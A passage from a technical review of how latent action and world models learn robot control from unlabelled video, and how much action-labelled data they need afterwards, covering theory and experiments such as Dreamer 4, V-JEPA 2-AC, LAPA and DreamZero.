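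The habits have to differ a lot, though. Schur's method chooses the least extreme effects that fit the data. For Ann and Ben, it would infer one action that opens the door 90 percent of the time and another that opens it 30 percent of the time. That is right only if Ann always took one action and Ben always took the other. If the door opens exactly when someone pushes it, and Ann pushes more often than Ben, the inference is wrong. Internet video also rarely shows many identifiable people using the same door.

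### A latent action model simple enough to solve

To work out exactly what training a latent action model produces, Zhang, Pearce and colleagues (2025), in *What Do Latent Action Models Actually Learn?*, replaced its neural networks with linear ones. They describe each frame as a list of numbers and assume that

$$o' = o + q + \varepsilon, \qquad q = Xa.$$

Here $q$ is the controllable change, which the matrix $X$ computes from the action, and $\varepsilon$ is the exogenous change. The inverse model produces the latent action $z$, and the forward model uses it to predict the next frame:

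$$z = Co + Do', \qquad \hat{o}' = Ao + Bz.$$

Training adjusts the four matrices $A$, $B$, $C$ and $D$ to minimise the average squared difference between $\hat{o}'$ and $o'$. The latent action has far fewer numbers than the frame.

Substituting the first equation into the others gives the prediction error:

$$o' - \hat{o}' = (I - A - BC - BD)\,o + (I - BD)(q + \varepsilon).$$

Suppose that neither kind of change is correlated with the present frame. The average squared error is then the sum of the errors from the two terms. The matrix $A$ appears only in the first term, so training can set $A = I - BC - BD$ and remove that term completely. What remains is

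$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\bigl\lVert (I - BD)(q + \varepsilon) \bigr\rVert^2.$$

The matrix $D$ compresses the total change into the latent action, and $B$ expands it again. A latent action with $d$ numbers can preserve at most $d$ directions of change. The error is smallest when those are the directions in which $q + \varepsilon$ varies most, regardless of how much of the variation comes from $q$ or $\varepsilon$. Principal component analysis (PCA), a standard statistical method for summarising data, finds these directions, so training the linear model amounts to PCA on the sum of the two changes. The remaining loss is the variance in the discarded directions.

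Take a frame with two numbers, the position of a cup and the position of a shadow on the wall. The robot's pushes move the cup with a variance of 4. Clouds move the shadow independently, and the latent action is a single number. It can record either movement, and the loss is the variance of the other:

| Variance of the shadow's movement | Loss if the latent action records the push | Loss if it records the shadow | Result of training |
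|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9 | 4 | Shadow |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | Push |

When the shadow's variance is 9, the trained latent action contains no information about the push, although the model has reached the lowest loss possible with one number. Adding a second number would bring the loss to zero, but the latent action would then describe the shadow as well as the push. In simulations with 128-number frames and eight-number actions, Zhang, Pearce and colleagues also found that latent actions of every size encoded the exogenous change when it was stronger than the controllable one.

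Variance here depends on how the frame represents the scene, and in pixels large areas again contribute more variance than small objects. Random sensor noise does less harm because it adds the same variance in every direction, which leaves the order of the directions unchanged.

In this model, if there is no exogenous change and the latent action has at least as many numbers as the real one, the loss falls to zero and the latent action contains all the information in the real action, even though training used no labels. It may use different units or mix the components, but a linear conversion recovers the real action. Assuming no exogenous change is reasonable for some simple video games and a tidy laboratory bench, but not for most internet video.

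Even then, the latent action may include part of the present frame. For example, it could equal the length of the push plus half the cup's position, and the forward model would then subtract the position term. Such a code allows perfect prediction but is awkward for a robot controller, because the same push has a different code at each position. Zhang, Pearce and colleagues show that a common training trick prevents this. Developers randomly distort both frames one way for the inverse model and another way for the forward model, so position information in the code no longer helps prediction.

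### Why varied behaviour helps

So far the pushes have been unrelated to the present frame, but a skilled person usually chooses an action based on what they see. If everyone pushes the cup five centimetres to the right whenever it is at the left edge of the table, the forward model can predict the push from the cup's position, and the latent action doesn't have to record it.

Suppose the shadow's variance is 2 and the push's is still 4, so the latent action records the push. If the cup's position predicts three quarters of the push's variance, the forward model can account for that part without the latent action, leaving a variance of 1. The latent action then records the shadow instead, even though the cup and the shadow move as much as before.

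In the simulations, latent actions likewise contained less information about the real action as behaviour became more predictable. Recordings of experts doing a task well may therefore be poor for learning latent actions, and clips of people trying different things in the same situation are more useful. This is inconvenient for robotics because teleoperators usually try to demonstrate a task efficiently.

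Lachapelle (2025), in *On the Identifiability of Latent Action Policies*, reaches a similar conclusion without assuming linear networks. The proof covers actions from a fixed list, such as left and right, and a training objective that discourages uncertain codes. It guarantees that each action gets its own code, with the same meaning everywhere, under four conditions:

- The effect of each action changes smoothly with the situation.
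- Different actions always have different effects.
- The situations in which people take a given action form one connected region.
- Any two actions have some situations in common.

The last condition also requires varied behaviour. If people always push left at one table and right at another, a single code can stand for both, because the forward model can distinguish the tables. Without the third condition, code 1 might mean left in one kitchen and right in another. Lachapelle also assumes that the present frame and the action determine the next frame exactly. This excludes the automatic door and the moving shadow, so the theorem does not cover the main difficulty with ordinary video.

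### How the future background gets into the latent action

In the table above, the latent action could exclude the weaker shadow because the shadow moved in its own direction. *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026) assumes instead that background changes disturb every direction of the observation at least slightly. It proves that the best-trained linear model then always puts some information about the future background into its latent action.

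The forward model must predict the whole next frame, including the background, from only the present frame and the latent action. Only the inverse model receives the next frame, so information about unpredictable background changes can reach the forward model only through the latent action. Including this information lowers the loss, so the best latent action must contain it.

Lee and colleagues tested this leakage in LAPA, which learns latent actions from video. They used robot videos from the Bridge V2 dataset, together with altered copies in which a simulated robot of a different type made the same movements. They gave LAPA's inverse model the present frame from the original video and the next frame from the altered copy. The forward model then predicted the next frame from the original present frame and that latent action. If the latent action described only the movement, the prediction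 would show the original robot one step later.

Instead, the prediction looked like the altered robot, so the latent action had clearly carried the robot's appearance along with its movement. The researchers measured similarity by peak signal-to-noise ratio, where a drop of 10 decibels (dB) means a tenfold increase in squared error. Compared with the original next frame, the swapped prediction scored 7.3 dB worse than LAPA's normal prediction, or about 5.4 times the squared error. Compared with the altered next frame, it scored only 1.9 dB worse than a prediction made entirely from altered frames, or about 1.5 times the squared error. The altered images were slightly harder for LAPA, but that accounted for a drop of only 1.4 dB.

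A latent action can leak some information about the next frame without copying all of it. In *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild*, Garrido, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026) joined unrelated videos to create sudden scene cuts. If a latent action contained a complete copy of the next frame, the model would predict the frame after a cut as accurately as any other. Instead, the error rose to between 2.0 and 2.5 times its usual level for every type and size of latent action tested. Some information about the new scene did get through, more with larger latent actions, but the reconstructions were extremely poor.

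The two results are compatible. After a scene cut, a latent action would have to transmit everything in the picture, whereas in the LAPA test it only had to transmit the look of a robot arm in an otherwise familiar scene. Garrido and colleagues also used features from V-JEPA 2 instead of pixels. Their latent actions could still capture a person walking into the room, which is a reasonable "action" for a general model of video but an exogenous change for a robot across the room.

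### What features and a few labels can fix

Learned features can reduce the problem by making background changes look smaller. Lee and colleagues split the average size of the exogenous change into two factors:

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert\varepsilon\rVert^2 = P(\text{background changes}) \times \mathbb{E}\bigl[\text{squared shift in the observation} \mid \text{background changes}\bigr].$$

Developers can't do much about how often the background changes without discarding video, but their choice of encoder controls how large a shift each change produces. Suppose the background changes in half of all frame pairs and shifts the pixels by a squared distance of 18 on average. The product of the two is 9, as in the case where the latent action recorded the shadow. If an encoder reduced the shift to 2 and left the push's variance at 4, the product would fall to 1 and the latent action would record the push.

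A few action labels can also help, by letting developers add a second penalty for failing to predict the real action from the latent one, applied only to the labelled examples. If the shadow's variance is 9, as in the earlier case, and this penalty has weight $w$, a latent action that records the shadow now has a total penalty of $4 + 4w$, while one that records the push still has a penalty of 9. Recording the push therefore gives the lower penalty once $w$ exceeds 1.25. Developers choose the weight, so it doesn't have to depend on how many labels they have. In principle, a small number of labels can be enough, because they only have to show which direction of change belongs to the action.

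In the simulations by Zhang, Pearce and colleagues, strong exogenous change made the latent actions worse, but labelling 1 percent of the data was enough to correct this. Their proof is weaker than this result because it guarantees a perfect latent action only when the label penalty has unlimited weight. The proof also assumes that the labels come from the same kind of scene as the unlabelled video, so labels from a robot may help less with videos of people cooking.

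Optical flow, an estimate of how each part of the picture moves between frames, can replace action labels because software computes it from the video itself. It is less sensitive than raw pixels to changes in colour or lighting, but it still registers a person walking past. Another method needs two versions of the same movement, for instance from two cameras. The inverse model infers the latent action from one version, and the forward model must use it to predict the other. Details that appear in only one version don't help the prediction, so training tends to drop them.

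Lee and colleagues compared these remedies on Bridge V2, using non-linear networks and a frame-swap test:

| Training method | Error in predicting the real action from the latent one (normalised) | Similarity to the altered frame minus similarity to the true frame |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.419 | +0.69 dB |
| Predicting across two versions | 0.359 | −3.18 dB |
| Features from DINOv2, a pretrained image encoder | 0.315 | −3.36 dB |
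| Extra target that the background barely affects, such as action labels or optical flow | 0.120 | −3.95 dB |

The positive number for standard training in the table means its predictions looked more like the altered frame than the true one. All three remedies reversed this. But less leakage does not guarantee a much better latent action, since predicting across two versions removed most of the leakage but reduced the action error by only about a seventh.

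The remedies also helped with control. In a simulated running task with shifting colours and camera angles, they raised the normalised score from a low 0.05 with standard latent actions to between 0.15 and 0.18.

The proofs cover only linear models with additive changes, but Lee and colleagues also trained non-linear networks on a small grid in which one square moved and a row of pixels flickered at random. As the linear theory predicts, standard latent actions recorded more of the flicker as it grew brighter. Adding action labels for 1 percent of the data largely prevented this. The numerical thresholds, such as 1.25 for the weight, come from the linear example and shouldn't be applied to a large video model.

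Full action labels do not remove every ambiguity either. *CAUSALWAM* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2026) studies world-action models trained on demonstrations with commands. It examines which parts of a scene cause the demonstrator's action, whereas work on latent actions concerns what the action causes. When a robot stacks blocks, the positions of the blocks determine the movement and the tablecloth doesn't. But if a certain tablecloth tends to appear with certain block positions, a controller that partly relies on the cloth can fit the demonstrations just as well, and may then fail when the cloth changes.

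Cheng and colleagues prove that a model can separate the relevant parts of a scene from the rest if it fits the demonstrations with as few links as possible between parts of the scene and parts of the action. The proof also assumes, among other conditions, that each part of the action responds in sufficiently varied ways to its causes. The researchers added a simplified version of the limit on links to Nvidia's Cosmos 3, and overall success rates rose in two simulated test suites and on a real Franka arm. The method learns from demonstrated actions, so a base model like Orca's could use it only later, when it trains on labelled robot data.

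### Predicting the next state without latent actions

Orca may not use latent actions. If its base model predicts the next state from earlier ones, it has no latent action that could encode the shadow instead of the push. But *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) shows that such a model learns the future averaged over whatever the people in the video usually do.

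Take a waiter balancing a tray. Let $s$ be its tilt, and suppose the tilt grows by 20 percent at each step unless the waiter makes a correction $a$:

$$s' = 1.2\,s + a, \qquad a = -0.7\,s, \qquad \text{so } s' = 0.5\,s.$$

A next-state model trained on videos of this waiter learns that the tilt halves at each step. Its predictions are accurate for the videos, but a robot that relied on them would act as if the tray levelled itself. If the waiter's corrections vary at random around $-0.7s$, the average prediction is still $0.5s$, so varied behaviour alone doesn't help a model that doesn't represent the action.

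Adding labels later solves the problem only if the labelled actions vary independently of the state. If the waiter always corrects by exactly $-0.7s$, the labels fit $s' = 0.5s$, in which the action has no effect, as well as they fit the true equation. A little independent variation makes the true equation identifiable in principle, but small errors can still grow. In the setting that Zhang, Guan and colleagues analyse, if 1 percent of the action's variance is independent of the state, a model's squared error can be 100 times larger for freely chosen actions than for demonstrated ones. In their simulations, planners built on such models ended far from the goal, and the error nearly disappeared once the training actions varied enough. The variety of any robot data that BAAI used to adapt Orca could therefore matter as much as its quantity.

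A next-state model can still learn a good description of the scene. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, study a version of JEPA that makes the features of successive frames as similar as possible while forcing all the features together to follow a bell-shaped Gaussian distribution. Suppose each hidden quantity, such as the position of the cup, has a correlation of 0.9 from one frame to the next. A feature proportional to that quantity has the same correlation, but one based on its square has only 0.81, and one based on its cube about 0.73. Training therefore favours features that do not distort the hidden quantities.

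Klindt and colleagues prove that if the hidden quantities are independent and Gaussian and all change at the same rate, the features recover them exactly without action labels, apart from a rotation that may mix them together. Within the broader class of worlds they consider, the guarantee holds only for Gaussian quantities, which rules out a door that is nearly always fully open or fully shut. The theorem shows that the features can include both the cup and the shadow, but it doesn't identify which of them a robot can move. *I Act Therefore I Am* (2026) makes the related point that accurate prediction does not generally recover the causes behind what a model observes, and sets out assumptions under which a JEPA can recover them.

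Keeping everything in the features is harmless if there is room for it. For cases where there isn't, *Towards Principled Representation Learning from Videos for Reinforcement Learning* (Misra, Saran and colleagues, 2024) proves that predicting future frames can find the states that matter for control, as long as the videos cover all of those states, different states lead to different futures, and no exogenous change persists from frame to frame. When such change is present, learning from video can be exponentially harder than learning from data with action labels.

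In one example, a screen shows many identical mazes, each with a player, and the agent controls only one. With action labels, a learner can find the player that responds to the key presses and ignore the rest. Video alone doesn't show which player that is, so a description that is sure to include the agent's maze has to record all of them. If each maze has 100 possible positions, the agent's own maze has 100 states, but nine mazes together have $100^9$, or a billion billion.

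Real scenes are rarely this symmetrical, and next-frame prediction did better in Misra and colleagues' experiments than in the worst case. They trained encoders on videos of simple games, then trained agents to play using those encoders unchanged. In one game the agent had to reach a key in a grid while ten coloured diamonds drifted across the picture. Agents using next-frame prediction still learned, but performed much worse than without the diamonds. A method that learned to judge whether two frames belonged to the same sequence failed completely, probably because the diamonds alone were enough to judge this. An encoder trained with action labels still worked well.

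The impossibility result applies to a compact encoder that stays frozen while the agent learns its task. It would be relevant to Orca only if BAAI froze the base model during adaptation, since retraining that model on labelled demonstrations could correct its features.

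## Experiments on how much action data is needed after watching

In theory a few action labels can be enough, but the proofs don't establish how many hours of action data a real robot needs. Several research groups have tried to find out by training a model on action-free video and adding some action data. Some measured how accurately the model predicts the next frames given an action. Others measured how often a robot completed a task, which is a harder test because the system also has to choose the action.

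### Predicting frames in Minecraft

Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) made the most direct measurement in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*. They trained a world model called Dreamer 4 on 2,541 hours of people playing the video game Minecraft, recorded with every key press and mouse movement. They trained five versions on all the video, with these actions included for 0, 10, 100, 1,000 or all 2,541 hours. Where actions were missing, the model received a placeholder.

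For the test, each version received a stretch of unfamiliar play and the player's next actions, and generated the next 16 frames, less than a second of play. Hafner and colleagues compared these with the real frames in two ways. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) depends only on the average squared error of the pixels. Structural similarity (SSIM) compares the pattern of light and dark in a small patch $x$ of one image with the same patch $y$ of the other:

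$$\mathrm{SSIM}(x,y) = \frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y + c_1)(2\sigma_{xy} + c_2)}{(\mu_x^2 + \mu_y^2 + c_1)(\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2 + c_2)}.$$

Here $\mu$ is a patch's average brightness, $\sigma^2$ is its variance, $\sigma_{xy}$ is the covariance of the two patches, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are small constants that prevent division by zero. Identical patches score 1. A generated wall that is slightly too dark all over gets a lower PSNR but keeps most of its SSIM.

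Even a model without any actions gets some credit on both measures, because successive frames look alike. The researchers therefore reported how much of the gain from full labels each version achieved. If $Q(h)$ is the score with $h$ hours of actions, that share is

$$\frac{Q(h) - Q(0)}{Q(2541) - Q(0)}.$$

Ten hours of actions, or 0.4 percent of the total, gave 53 percent of the PSNR gain and 75 percent of the SSIM gain. A hundred hours gave 85 percent of the PSNR gain and all of the SSIM gain. Both subsets were taken from the start of the dataset, so they covered fewer players and game worlds than a random selection would have.

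A model can raise both scores considerably just by learning what the mouse does, because nearly every pixel changes when a player turns. Whether a block breaks affects only a small part of the picture, so the percentages don't measure how much of the game the model has learned. Minecraft is also a favourable case because little of the change between frames is caused by something other than the player's actions.

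Hafner and colleagues also trained a model on video from all three of Minecraft's worlds but gave it actions only for the Overworld, the ordinary world of forests and oceans. In the Nether, an underworld of lava and red blocks, and the End, which has yellow blocks and black towers, the model still achieved 76 percent of the PSNR gain and 80 percent of the SSIM gain. The action-free video was essential, since a model trained only on the Overworld did poorly when it started from Nether frames.

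The player's body and controls are the same in all three worlds, so the experiment is like moving one robot arm to a new room. The result is encouraging for a robot that has to work in an unfamiliar kitchen, but it doesn't show that action labels from one robot would work for another.

### Playing the game

Dreamer 4 can also find diamonds in Minecraft, which takes an experienced person about 20 minutes and 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. The agent learned by practising inside the world model, without access to the real game. It played 1,000 one-hour games, making an iron pickaxe in 29 percent of them and obtaining a diamond in 0.7 percent.

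That agent's world model was trained with all 2,541 hours of actions. Hafner and colleagues don't report an agent built on the model trained with only 100 hours of actions, so their finding about small amounts of action data applies to prediction, not play. A model that is nearly as accurate on average might still be wrong about the few events that matter for getting a diamond, such as whether a pickaxe breaks the ore.

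An earlier system, OpenAI's VPT, learned control mostly from unlabelled video. OpenAI trained an inverse dynamics model on recorded actions, used it to guess the actions in 270,000 hours of YouTube videos, and trained an agent on the guesses. In Hafner and colleagues' comparison, this agent made sticks in 53 percent of Minecraft games and rarely got further. Their own newer network did better after training on about a hundredth as much video, all of it with recorded actions. The networks also differ in design, so this result doesn't show that the YouTube videos were useless.

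### V-JEPA 2 on a robot arm

Robots provide a more relevant test for Orca. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, trained Meta's model in two stages, and only the second used actions. In the first, training hid patches of internet video clips and had the model predict their features:

$$\min_{\theta,\phi}\;\bigl\lVert P_\phi(\Delta, E_\theta(x)) - \mathrm{sg}\bigl(E_{\bar\theta}(y)\bigr)\bigr\rVert_1.$$

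The encoder $E_\theta$ receives the clip $x$ with patches missing, and $\Delta$ tells the predictor $P_\phi$ where the gaps are. A slowly updated copy of the encoder computes the targets from the complete clip $y$. The operation sg prevents training from changing that copy directly, which helps avoid collapse. Because the gaps can be anywhere in the clip, this stage isn't strictly next-state prediction.

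The researchers then froze the encoder and trained a new 300-million-parameter predictor, V-JEPA 2-AC, on less than 62 hours of DROID recordings. The predictor takes the encoder's features so far, the arm's position and an action, and predicts the features a quarter of a second later.

The predictor received actions along with the DROID recordings, although Assran and colleagues call the recordings "unlabeled", meaning they had no rewards, task descriptions or marks for success. Each action consisted of seven numbers for how the gripper moved, turned and opened or closed between two frames. The researchers calculated these numbers from the arm's recorded positions, not from the operator's commands. In practice they served as action labels, and ordinary internet video has nothing equivalent.

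A person tells the robot what to do with a photograph of the result. The encoder converts the photograph into features $z_g$, and the system looks for the actions whose predicted result is closest to them:

$$a^*_{1:T} = \arg\min_{a_{1:T}} \bigl\lVert P(a_{1:T};\, s_k, z_k) - z_g \bigr\rVert_1,$$

where $s_k$ is the arm's present position and $z_k$ the features of the present image. The system samples 800 random movements, predicts the result of each, and keeps the best ones. It then samples new movements around those, and repeats this ten times. The robot makes the chosen movement, which can be up to about 13 centimetres, and the camera takes a new picture for the next round. One movement takes 16 seconds to choose on a single graphics card.

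The search looked only one movement ahead, so it needed intermediate goals. If the only photograph showed a cup and the gripper at the far end of the table, the system might send the gripper there without the cup, because that gave the closest match after one movement. The researchers therefore divided pick-and-place tasks into steps by supplying three photographs, which showed the object in the gripper, near its destination and in its final place. The system switched from one photograph to the next after a fixed number of movements.

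They tested the model on two Franka arms in labs that don't appear in DROID, with ten trials per task in each lab. For comparison, they fine-tuned Octo, an open robot model, on all of DROID and gave it goal images too.

| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC, successes in 20 trials | Octo, successes in 20 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 20 | 20 |
| Grasp a cup | 13 | 3 |
| Grasp a box | 5 | 0 |
| Move while holding a cup | 15 | 3 |
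| Move while holding a box | 15 | 14 |
| Pick up and place a cup | 16 | 3 |
| Pick up and place a box | 13 | 2 |

V-JEPA 2-AC was clearly better at most tasks that involved objects, though the exact success rates are uncertain after only 20 trials. For 16 successes in 20 trials, the 95% confidence interval is about 58 to 92 percent. Oddly, the robot picked up and placed the box 13 times but passed the grasping test with it only 5 times. The two tests probably differed in difficulty or scoring.

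These results show that 62 hours of action data can be enough for simple tasks with one type of arm, but not how much the million hours of video contributed. A similar planner without the video pretraining would be a fairer comparison than Octo, which has a different design and doesn't plan. The robot also depended on where the camera was placed. The base of the arm was often out of view, which made it hard for the model to infer which way a command would move the gripper, and the researchers tried several camera positions before finding one that worked.

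More video didn't guarantee better control either. Assran and colleagues took a version of Nvidia's Cosmos that had learned from 20 million hours of video and fine-tuned it on DROID with actions. It reached the target position in 80 percent of trials but never grasped the cup. Cosmos generates video, which is slow, so it took four minutes to compare a tenth as many movements per round. Its failures may come partly from this weaker search.

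### Better predictions and better control

Meta's next model in this line used more than 100 times as much action data as V-JEPA 2-AC. *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026) kept an encoder trained on action-free video but trained the predictor on 6,692 hours of recordings with actions, from 12 types of robot. Given one photograph of the final result and no intermediate ones, the largest version, with eight billion parameters, succeeded in 67 percent of grasping trials, 50 percent of lifting trials and 27 percent of pick-and-place trials. The pick-and-place figure isn't directly comparable with V-JEPA 2-AC's results, because planning the whole task from a single photograph is harder.

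Zholus and colleagues also examined whether better predictions lead to better control. They trained models with 22 million to eight billion parameters and found that prediction error in unfamiliar scenes fell steadily as they used more computation. In simple simulated reaching tasks, control improved as predictions did. But when they put a kitchen appliance between the gripper and its target, smaller models often beat larger ones, even though the larger ones predicted better.

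Training had the models continue from their own predictions for only two steps, but planning a route around an obstacle requires a longer forecast. After the researchers extended this to ten steps in the final phase of training, more computation again improved control. In a task that required pushing an object, no model succeeded until training had used about $10^{22}$ arithmetic operations, although prediction error could keep falling before that point.

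The part of the system that learns from actions can matter as much as the features it receives, so a weak result for a robot doesn't prove that its video pretraining failed. *Slot-JEPA* (2026) compares planners for a robot arm after fine-tuning on DROID. With features from V-JEPA 2.1, a later version of Meta's encoder, a standard predictor succeeded in 35.2 percent of trials and a different predictor succeeded in 58.3 percent. The full system, which also represents the scene as separate objects, reached 86.1 percent.

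### Latent actions on robots

V-JEPA 2-AC introduces actions only after the video stage. Latent action methods try to learn something like them from the video itself, despite the risk that the code records a shadow instead of a push. An early example is LAPA, which Ye, Jang and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Action Pretraining from Videos*, trained in three steps:

1. An inverse model assigns a code to each pair of frames. The code has four symbols from a set of eight, so there are only 4,096 possibilities.
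2. A vision-language model learns to predict the code from the current image and a written instruction.
3. The researchers replace its output layer with one for robot commands and fine-tune the model on labelled demonstrations.

In one simulated test, an arm pushed blocks around a table. LAPA learned from 181,000 recordings without labels and 1,000 with them, and succeeded in 62.0 percent of trials on familiar kinds of task. The same network trained only on the 1,000 labelled recordings succeeded in 15.6 percent, and a version pretrained with real actions in 77.0 percent. Latent actions gave about three quarters of the improvement that real actions gave. When the unlabelled video came from real robots instead of the simulator, LAPA succeeded in 33.6 percent of trials and the version with real actions in 64.8 percent, so latent actions gave a little over a third of the improvement.

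The team also tested a Franka arm on three real tasks, with 150 labelled demonstrations for each task and 54 trials per model. LAPA, pretrained on robot videos without the commands, scored 50.1 percent. OpenVLA, pretrained on 970,000 demonstrations with their commands, scored 43.9 percent, and LAPA's network without pretraining scored 21.2 percent. LAPA's pretraining clearly helped, but its 6.2-point lead over OpenVLA is uncertain. The standard error of that difference would be about 10 points with pass-or-fail scoring, and is probably somewhat smaller because the test gave partial credit.

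LAPA reached the right object in 83 percent of trials, compared with 67 percent for OpenVLA, but it often closed the gripper too early. This is a plausible weakness for a method that learns general movement from video and precise control from only a few hundred demonstrations. When pretrained only on 220,000 clips of people handling everyday objects, LAPA scored 34.0 percent. Human video was useful, but less so than robot video.

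Praveen, Rouzbayani and colleagues (2026), in *ReLAP*, published a newer version of the idea. LAPA's codes only have to explain one change at a time. ReLAP also requires a series of them to work together. In its first stage, an inverse model infers four latent actions, each with 16 numbers, from five frames that span 1.6 seconds. A forward model then starts from the features of the first frame and applies the latent actions in turn, using its own predictions:

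$$\hat{z}_0 = z_0, \qquad \hat{z}_{t+1} = F(\hat{z}_t, u_t), \qquad t = 0, \dots, 3.$$

If the code for reaching towards a cup is slightly wrong, the predicted gripper will be in the wrong place when the grasp begins. That error then helps correct the earlier code. A second loss compares each one-step prediction with the real next frame, and a third keeps the codes compact.

In the second stage, a vision-language model learns to predict all four latent actions from the first image and an instruction. It doesn't see the later frames because a robot won't have them when it acts. The model trains with action labels only in the third stage, on about 2,000 simulated demonstrations from LIBERO, a set of 40 manipulation tasks. It learns to output eight robot commands at a time, and once trained, it no longer needs the latent actions.

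ReLAP succeeded in 1,958 of 2,000 trials on those 40 tasks, or 97.9 percent. Praveen and colleagues list a score of only 65.7 percent for LAPA, but several recent competing models score between 95 and 98 percent, including two whose pretraining used real actions. LIBERO is therefore too easy to show whether action labels in pretraining still matter. The comparison also lacks a version of ReLAP trained only on the 2,000 demonstrations, so it is unclear how much the first two stages contributed.

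On LIBERO-Plus, which alters the same tasks in seven ways, ReLAP averaged 70.0 percent without further training. It succeeded in 95.5 percent of trials with changed lighting but only 20.5 percent with a changed camera position. VLA-JEPA, one of the comparison models pretrained with real actions, averaged 79.5 percent overall and 63.3 percent with the camera changes. Praveen and colleagues suspect that ReLAP's weakness comes from using only one camera in the second stage. VLA-JEPA was trained with two, so the gap isn't clear evidence that action labels help.

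The researchers also tested how well a linear formula could recover real robot movements from the latent actions. It explained 36 percent of the variation in movements in the Bridge V2 robot videos and 53 percent in LIBERO. The latent actions therefore contain some information about the robot's movement, but the rest is either absent or in a form that a linear formula can't recover.

### Replacing demonstrations with video

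None of these tests shows how many demonstrations a given amount of video can replace. For that, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *WALA*, varied the labelled demonstrations and the action-free video separately. Their controller learns from both at once, with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = m\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{act}} + \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}} + \lambda_2 \mathcal{L}_{\text{world}}.$$

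The switch $m$ is 1 for recordings with action labels and 0 for the rest. The first term penalises wrong commands. The second trains the controller to match latent actions inferred from the video, and the third trains it to predict how the scene's features and depth will change. The controller therefore learns from unlabelled recordings through the last two terms.

The simulated test had 24 tasks with 1,000 demonstrations each:

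| Labelled demonstrations | Controller with only the command loss | WALA |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 18.1% | 53.9% |
| All | 54.2% | 75.2% |

WALA did about as well with a tenth of the action labels as the simpler controller did with all of them. Adding video from the same tasks, with the actions withheld, raised its success rate by another 13.9 points.

Liu and colleagues' ablation suggests that most of WALA's advantage with all the labels came from getting more information out of the labelled demonstrations, rather than from watching extra video. Adding only the prediction of future features and depth raised the simpler controller from 54.2 to 67.8 percent, without any pretraining of the latent action model. That gain is 13.6 of the 21 points between the original controller and WALA.

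*XPACE* (2026) tests the effect of video more cleanly. It trains a pretrained video generator on additional action-free video, saving copies after none, an eighth, a quarter, half and all of it. Each copy then gets the same training on actions. The extra video lowered the error in predicting recorded commands. This is good evidence that watching helps, but a lower error on recordings doesn't necessarily mean that a robot completes more tasks.

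Liu and colleagues tested a real robot on four tasks, with 30 trials each. With 50 demonstrations per task, it succeeded in 63.3 percent of trials. Adding 400 videos per task of people doing similar work raised this to 74.2 percent, almost the same as the 75.0 percent it achieved with 200 demonstrations and no human video. On these figures, the 400 videos replaced 150 demonstrations. But the gain of 10.8 points has a 95 percent interval from about −1 to 22, so the number of demonstrations the videos can replace is very uncertain.

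The videos helped even on some tasks for which the robot had no demonstrations. Success at picking up and placing bread rose from 9 to 24 of 30 trials after the controller trained on 150 human videos of the task. Success at placing two apples on a plate rose from 0 to 8. The controller had already learned to move the arm from labelled demonstrations of other tasks. Liu and colleagues suggest that the videos helped it apply familiar movements to new objects but didn't teach it new movements.

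### Minutes of video after 500 hours of commands

Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026) report the smallest figures for action data in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*. At Nvidia, they built DreamZero, a 14-billion-parameter system, from a video generator trained on web video. They trained it to predict frames and commands together on about 500 hours of teleoperated work by a two-armed robot, the AgiBot G1.

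They then collected eight demonstrations of each of nine tasks that were missing from those 500 hours. People performed them in 12 minutes of video, and a different two-armed robot, the YAM, performed them in 20 minutes. DreamZero trained on one set or the other without actions, mixed equally with its original labelled data. The scores measure progress through each task:

| Additional video | Average progress on the nine tasks | Standard error |
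|---|---|---|
| None | 38.3% | 7.6 points |
| People, 12 minutes | 54.3% | 10.4 points |
| YAM robot, 20 minutes | 55.4% | 9.5 points |

The gains of 16 and 17 points (about 42 and 45 percent in relative terms) are small compared with their uncertainty. If the scores are independent, the gain from human video has a standard error of about 13 points, so its 95% interval runs from about −9 to 41. The original model used for comparison also didn't receive the additional 10,000 training steps, so some of the improvement might have come from more training on the labelled data.

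The result is still plausible because DreamZero could already convert a predicted video into commands for its own robot, and only had to learn what the new tasks look like. Most of its failures came from bad video predictions, which the robot then followed accurately. Better prediction can therefore directly improve control in this kind of system.

Ye and colleagues also adapted DreamZero to the YAM with 55 recordings, about 30 minutes, of the robot doing 11 tasks. Unlike the 20 minutes above, these recordings included actions. The robot then followed instructions involving unfamiliar objects such as teddy bears and paper bags, but the researchers give no success rate. Both robots have two arms with similar grippers, so a robot with a different body might need more data.

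### What "without action labels" means in each system

These systems left out action labels at different points, and several still depended on video from teleoperated robots:

| System | Video used without actions | Action data | What the test measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dreamer 4 | Minecraft play with the key presses hidden | 10 or 100 hours from the same game | Accuracy of generated frames |
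| V-JEPA 2-AC | Internet video | Under 62 hours of arm movements | Success on real robots |
| LAPA | Robot recordings without their commands, or clips of people | 1,000 simulated or 450 real demonstrations | Success in simulation and on a real robot |
| ReLAP | Mostly robot recordings, with some video of people | About 2,000 simulated demonstrations | Success in simulation |
| WALA | Videos of people, including some of the test tasks | 50 or 200 demonstrations for each main real task | Success in simulation and on a real robot |
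| DreamZero | Web video, then 12 or 20 minutes of the test tasks | About 500 hours of teleoperation | Progress on real tasks |

The numbers in the third column come from different experiments, so they can't be ranked against each other. *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026) warns against using ratios of training hours to measure data efficiency when systems differ in the type of data, how it is counted and the training schedule. Needing 62 hours to learn to move one object with one arm could be less data-efficient than needing 500 hours to learn dozens of household tasks.

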